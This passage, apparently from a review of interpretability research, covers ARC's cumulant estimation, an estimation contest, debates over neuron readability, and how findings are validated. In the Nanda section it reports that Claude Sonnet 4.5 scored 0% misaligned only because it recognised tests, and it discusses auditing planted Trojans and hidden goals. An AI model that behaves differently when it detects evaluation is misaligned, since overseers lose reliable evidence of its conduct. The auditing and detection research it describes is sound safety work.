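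Neither version requires the estimator to check whether the explanation is true, so a false explanation could make a network look more accurate than it is, which cannot happen with a compact proof. ARC accepts this partly because some true facts have no short proof. For example, if a training procedure tried many random settings and kept an unusually unlucky one, an explanation could include that fact but could not prove it from the weights alone. ARC estimates that requiring the estimator to verify its explanation would multiply its running time by the size of the network, and doubts that this would be feasible in practice.

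### Passing cumulants through an untrained network

The best evidence for the principle so far comes from networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied MLPs with n neurons in every layer and normally distributed inputs. They estimated each network's average output over these inputs, whereas most theory of wide networks averages over possible weights.

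The method passes a description of all the inputs through the network at once. This description consists of cumulants, numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure skewness and its equivalent for groups of two or three neurons. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is 0, so the higher ones describe how far the activations are from normal.

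Each layer has two steps. The first multiplies the activations by the weights, and a simple formula gives the new cumulants exactly. If a neuron adds 0.6 times one input and 0.8 times another, and the inputs are independent with variance 1, its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The second step applies ReLU, which distorts the distribution. The researchers approximate ReLU with the first terms of a series of polynomials and use them to calculate the new cumulants. They repeat both steps for every layer and return the averages at the end.

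A small example shows why averages and variances alone are not enough. If a neuron's input has a normal distribution with average 0 and variance 1, its output after ReLU has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A second ReLU leaves this output unchanged because it is never negative, so the average should still be 0.40. But if we keep only the average and variance and treat the distribution as normal, we calculate an average of 0.48, because the normal distribution includes negative values that the second ReLU would set to zero. Higher-order cumulants correct such errors. The errors are also smaller in wide networks, where each neuron adds up many activations and the total is closer to normal.

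Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width n and any fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² and that the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU.

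They tested ReLU networks separately, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10–100 times with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers did not optimise their code.

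The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers changed the last step of a four-layer network so that its average output was the probability that a neuron exceeded a threshold. The algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random samples, which are of little use for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. It estimated probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times lower, with a relative error below 30%.

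This result does not test the role of explanations. In the terms of the matching sampling principle, the random weights are the context, and the explanation is empty because the network is untrained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, in which the inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training. Training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all, so the explanation would have to identify the important ones, which nobody has yet shown how to do.

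Another obstacle is that Wu and colleagues could start from a formula for the distribution of inputs, but nobody has one for the text that people give to a language model. They still conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can match any other method, given a record of how training produced the weights. If they are right, we could estimate how often one chess program would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the programs' strategies, without having them play. They call the conjecture bold, and results on untrained networks are weak evidence for it.

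### A contest between calculation and sampling

In mid-2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on these algorithms in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants receive the weights of random MLPs and estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last layer, using any method, including sampling. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, which is counted as at least 10%, and lower scores are better. ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

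The first full phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, reports that calculation was less accurate than sampling on these networks. For the same amount of arithmetic, his entry had 3.9 times the squared error of a sampling method that spreads its inputs evenly. He then found that one component used 61% of the computation but had no noticeable effect. Removing it would have lowered the ratio to 1.35. But a good sampler can also save arithmetic by skipping neurons that never fire, and against such a sampler the two ratios rise to 7.9 and 2.5.

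Pepper's entry differed from the algorithm that Wu and colleagues had tested. Tracking the third-order cumulants exactly would have required 1.4–3.4 times the whole budget, so he tracked a small part of them and trained corrections on about 499,000 other random networks. When he supplied the true averages and covariances at every layer, his method beat the evenly spread samples by a factor of 4.7. The problem was therefore keeping his estimates of these accurate through 32 layers within the budget.

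Another contestant measured the effects of width and depth separately, in a reply to Pepper's forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*. The contestant compared a calculation that tracked only averages and covariances with ordinary random sampling. The table gives the calculation's squared error divided by that of sampling when both use the same amount of arithmetic. A ratio below 1 means the calculation is more accurate.

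| Width | 8 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 3.24 | 2.42 |
| 256 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

In the contest's first phase, a simple calculation thus performed about as well as simple sampling, and better sampling methods were enough to win. More sophisticated calculations narrowed the gap but did not close it. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that one team cut the error of a third-order calculation by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of a carefully designed set of sample inputs.

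AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that variations on sampling tended to do best in the first phase. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods based on cumulants more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error from tracking cumulants up to order K is at most proportional to (depth/width)^K. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, so the conjectured bound for K = 3 is 512 times lower.

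The change reversed the result. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that ranked about tenth in September 2026 and used third-order cumulants with a simplified version of the fourth. The entrant reports a score about 200 times better than pure sampling. The published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so most of the work went into compressing it. Calculation can therefore beat sampling by a wide margin on networks of this shape, but the organisers chose the shape partly to make that possible.

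The entry also shows why a definition of "mechanistic" would be useful. To avoid tracking the fourth-order cumulants in full, 504aldo assumed that one part of them is a fixed multiple of the covariances at each layer. 504aldo fitted the multiples to eight example networks and does not know why the relationship holds. The method passes ARC's rule of thumb because it takes no random samples of inputs, but it does generalise from example networks. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that its judges are less interested in methods that rely heavily on fine-tuned constants, which leaves the judges to decide how much fitting is too much.

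### Explanations that nobody can read

People may be unable to follow the calculation behind an accurate estimate, and some would object that such a calculation is not an explanation. At a width of 256, the third-order cumulants of a single layer form an array of about 17 million numbers. They may give an accurate average, but nobody could learn how the network works by reading them. ARC accepts this and expects that an explanation of a trained network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Only the estimator would have to be able to use it. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

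The main advantage of not requiring explanations to be readable is that the approach could work even if networks use concepts that people cannot grasp, so it does not depend on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Readable accounts can also omit a great deal, as the 432-parameter network shows.

The main drawback of unreadable explanations is that people would find it harder to know when to trust an estimate. They can check the estimated probability of a common event against random samples, but an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is too rare for this, and the method is meant for such events. A readable explanation would at least let someone examine the claim that three conditions are independent. With an unreadable one, people would have to rely on the method's record on cases they can check, as when Wu and colleagues compared their estimates of rare events with billions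 of samples. A good record on small random networks might not carry over to a large trained one, especially since the estimator does not have to verify its explanation.

A developer deciding whether to release a model could use a reliable estimate of how often it will cause serious harm, even without understanding where the number comes from. That estimate alone would be less useful to an engineer who has to repair a fault, or to a provider who has to document a system's general logic for a regulator.

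## Validating findings that have no practical use yet

ARC's researchers know that their account of the 432-parameter network is incomplete, because they cannot calculate the network's accuracy from it. Most interpretability findings come with no such number to check them against. If an explanation has no task on which it could fail, people may judge it by how convincing it looks. Lee and colleagues cite Leavitt and Morcos, who complained that attention heatmaps and visualisations of components often build intuition about a model without providing any claim that an experiment could refute.

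One way to validate a finding is to require a practical application, because people can check whether a tool works. Researchers disagree about whether every finding should have to pass this test, and about what could replace it.

### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It compared them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) now regard this as a mistake. The team knew that lower reconstruction error was better, but not how low it had to be or what an SAE with a given error would be good for.

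The team learned more from testing a prediction that could fail. It expected a classifier built on a few readable SAE features to be more robust than an ordinary probe, and therefore to do better on data unlike its training data. This was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model, and the team cut back its work on them.

These results, like the benchmark results on locating named variables, are evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept that researchers can already label. They don't show that SAE features misdescribe the model. A classifier limited to a few SAE features can do worse than a probe because the information it needs is spread over many features, or is in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A probe can also do better without showing anything about mechanism, like the probe that recovered a − b from a network that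 never used it. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as a model's representations of which people or places it can recall facts about.

They now want researchers to choose a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. They also want researchers to try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail.

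Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

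Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough. But the 8% is informative only if subtracting the direction made the model misbehave by hiding the fact that it was being tested, rather than by damaging the model in some general way. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. One check would be to subtract random directions of the same size. A practical result therefore doesn't remove the need to validate the explanation behind it.

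Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every lie that a model plans more carefully.

### The case for understanding first

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding networks. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with wrong assumptions that a proper debugger would expose immediately. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

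Gao thinks researchers can measure the progress of ambitious research without practical tasks. One test replaces a model's activations with values simulated from written explanations, and another applies causal scrubbing or a successor to it. An explanation passes if the model's performance doesn't fall. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions and gradually make them stricter.

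Gao cites circuits of about six attention channels and neurons as evidence of progress. They explain behaviours roughly as complex as the IOI task, whose published circuit has 1,664 channels (26 heads with 64 channels each). However, the small circuits come from models that Gao's team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Even in those models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to understand than the ones in the selected circuits.

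A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible. The commenter argues that answering a question about a model with certainty requires knowing all of the model's details, in order to rule out any hidden structure that would invalidate the answer. If researchers settle for more reliable answers instead, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. The commenter seems right about full understanding, but Gao's tests don't require it. They can record partial progress wherever a technique scores above zero.

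In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They argue that a decade and a half of well-funded work has produced short-lived excitement and no lasting findings. One of their examples is feature visualisation, which produces images of what activates a neuron. Early images seemed to show neurons for things such as whiskers, but neurons often responded to several unrelated things, and images that weren't hand-picked were often too abstract to interpret.

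In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University lists counterexamples to the claim that interpretability has never been useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find an image classifier that was then the best available. The discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. These cases refute the claim, but a list of successes doesn't show how many findings led to nothing useful. A finding can also be useful without being very accurate. The standard account of induction scored poorly under causal scrubbing, but a designer can copy the idea of induction without knowing exactly how any existing model does it.

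A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. That is a good reason not to demand an application in advance, but Newton's example doesn't justify accepting a finding that makes no predictions. Astronomers could check his theory's predictions long before engineers had a use for it.

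Nanda and colleagues accept this kind of evidence. When a project aims to understand something, they allow any falsifiable prediction to serve as its proxy task. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. The two camps therefore agree that findings need tests, and disagree mostly about which research deserves more people.

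### The claim that neurons are already readable

A dispute that began in October 2026 shows that findings are hard to judge by readability alone. Much of the field had stopped studying individual neurons because of superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence.

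The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now says the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the neuron responds to V shapes in pictures without cats or cars, and whether it responds less to cats and cars after the V is edited out.

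Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should recover it from the combination of those neurons, but Cammarata reports that none do.

According to the essay, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of a modified InceptionV1, an image classifier, are "easily interpretable". Almost none were in the original's last layer, which Cammarata blames on the architecture. He changed the architecture but kept the network's size and training data the same. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Retraining the original design still produces deep layers that are hard to interpret, so the figure is evidence that such a network can have interpretable neurons, but not that networks in general do.

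The contrast with earlier work is just as large for language models. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The new essay reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

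These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the result changes with how many weak activations the auditor includes. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but occurred just before the word "boat". The software missed this connection because it processed only the text before each activation. Cammarata acknowledges these problems and calls the score a rough pointer.

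A more serious problem is that the essay's main explanation for mixed neurons could fit almost anything. Cammarata calls it "recursive generalization", which means that a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron could invent a similar chain for many unrelated pairs. The training history is a better test. If the explanation is right, the neuron detected "iy" first and reached the phrase through "diy". Cammarata says that neurons do develop this way whenever it has been possible to watch them during training.

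Critics quoted by MIT Technology Review doubted that the essay changes much. Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

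Hilton's figure of 0.01% and Cammarata's figure of 90% could both be correct, because describing each neuron does not by itself explain what the neurons compute together.

### Tests of the claim so far

Goodfire's more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), lists three ways neurons could have been the wrong unit of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire.

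They tested these possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another AI model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing the neuron's real activations with simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

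These predictions could have failed, but random text is an easy comparison, and most neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In 10,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of the flagged passages activate the neuron.

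inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the result about weak activations on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, nobody could read 286,000 of them to understand one prediction. The study has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, although a labelling experiment is planned.

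Other work supports the idea that neurons are more meaningful than they seemed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on inputs with little in common, such as text about the author of the fourth Gospel and text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features closely track single neurons, so some learned features may duplicate neurons the model already had.

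### What a formal test would require

The claim that most neurons are readable would be much easier to assess if researchers agreed on a procedure before looking at the neurons. It would need at least four parts:

1. Choose neurons at random from every layer, and decide in advance which weak activations count.
2. Write each description from one set of texts and test it on another, including unusual kinds of text.
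3. Mix in decoys, such as random directions, neurons from an untrained model, and fake neurons made by combining the texts that activate two unrelated ones. The judges should not know which are which.
4. Replace the activations of many neurons at once with values predicted from their descriptions, and measure how much the model's performance falls.

The decoys would show how easily judges find a pattern. If judges also found "one main job" for 60% of the fake neurons, the 90% for real ones would be much weaker evidence. The last step matters because errors that seem tolerable one at a time can add up, as they did when Redwood's team scrubbed the induction heads.

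The choice of texts needs particular care, because a description that works on ordinary web text might fail in situations outside the training data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that an original aim of the field was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in those situations.

Automatic scoring would make results easier to compare. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applied one such score to image models, language models and recordings from biological neurons, with 100 reference items and 10 queries per reference. But the score relies on similarity between inputs, so the "John" neuron could score poorly because its inputs differ, even though its effect is consistent. Researchers therefore also have to say whether "readable" refers to a neuron's inputs, its effects or both.

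### Predictions and planted faults

Prediction is the most general substitute for practical use, because even a finding with no application implies predictions about new inputs. These inputs must differ enough from the original ones for a wrong explanation to fail. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers had used chat-formatted text to identify an SAE feature for refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text, which more tests on chats might never have revealed.

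A correct prediction is evidence for a proposed mechanism only if other explanations would not have predicted the same thing. Someone who has read many of a chatbot's answers may predict its next refusal without knowing anything about its activations. Correctly predicting the effect of altering a particular activation is usually stronger evidence.

Blind tests with planted faults check whether a method can find something its users don't know. One group alters a model, and another tries to discover the change. In an interview with Filan (2023), Stephen Casper discussed a benchmark based on Trojans, which are hidden flaws deliberately put into a network. More recently, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to work out what it was. Nanda and colleagues cite this exercise as a proxy task that directly tests understanding.

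Suppose auditors examine eight models, each planted with one of ten possible faults, and correctly identify six of the faults. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well only about once in 43,000 tries. The test should also include models with no planted fault, because otherwise auditors who always report something suspicious could look better than they are.

Auditors who find a fault may not have needed interpretability to do so, since talking to the model or searching its training data is sometimes enough. A fair test would include a second group with the same time and information but no access to the model's internals. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled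 examples, so they may, like SAEs, be more useful for discovery than for detecting known concepts.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model to have a hidden goal may leave traces that an accidentally acquired goal would not. Methods that succeed on planted faults, like those that succeed on networks with built-in circuits, may therefore fail on natural cases.

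### Five measures instead of one

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating an interpretability finding in five ways, none of which requires a practical application.

| Measure | What it tests | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the parts a method calls important really affect the behaviour | Agreement between the method's ratings and the effects of interventions |
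| Completeness | How much of the behaviour or activation the finding explains | Share of the variance in an activation left unexplained |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that should not matter | Agreement across random seeds, settings or rephrased inputs |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Performance lost when researchers remove the parts |
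| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

Necessity and sufficiency scores can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a network has two copies of a circuit that computes the right answer, and needs only one. Removing the first copy has no effect, so its necessity is 0%. Running the network with only that copy gives the right answer every time, so its sufficiency is 100%. Either score alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the network contains another copy.

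Some scores depend heavily on the researcher's choices. Specificity, for example, is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour, divided by the total size of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If the effect is 3 on the target and 1 on each of two controls, specificity is 3/5, or 60%. Dropping one control raises it to 75%, although the model is the same.

Stability is necessary for many claims but is weak evidence that they are true, because a method can make the same mistake every time. For example, a probe might find sentiment in an untrained network with every random seed.

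The human interpretability measure comes closest to testing whether an explanation is more than convincing. People predict what the model will do on new inputs, with or without the explanation. If they are right 70% of the time with it and 55% without it, its utility is 15 percentage points. A persuasive but false explanation could have a utility of zero or less. But a simple summary of the model's past behaviour might also score well without describing its internal computation, so this measure cannot replace the causal ones.

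Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each method with baselines such as random directions and individual neurons, and reporting all five measures instead of only the favourable ones. They admit that other formulas could be reasonable and that their thresholds for success may be arbitrary. A full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies, especially because experiments with people are slow and subjective. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may also mean nothing to a doctor, and vice versa. Good scores on one task are not evidence that a method will work on another, since a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning.
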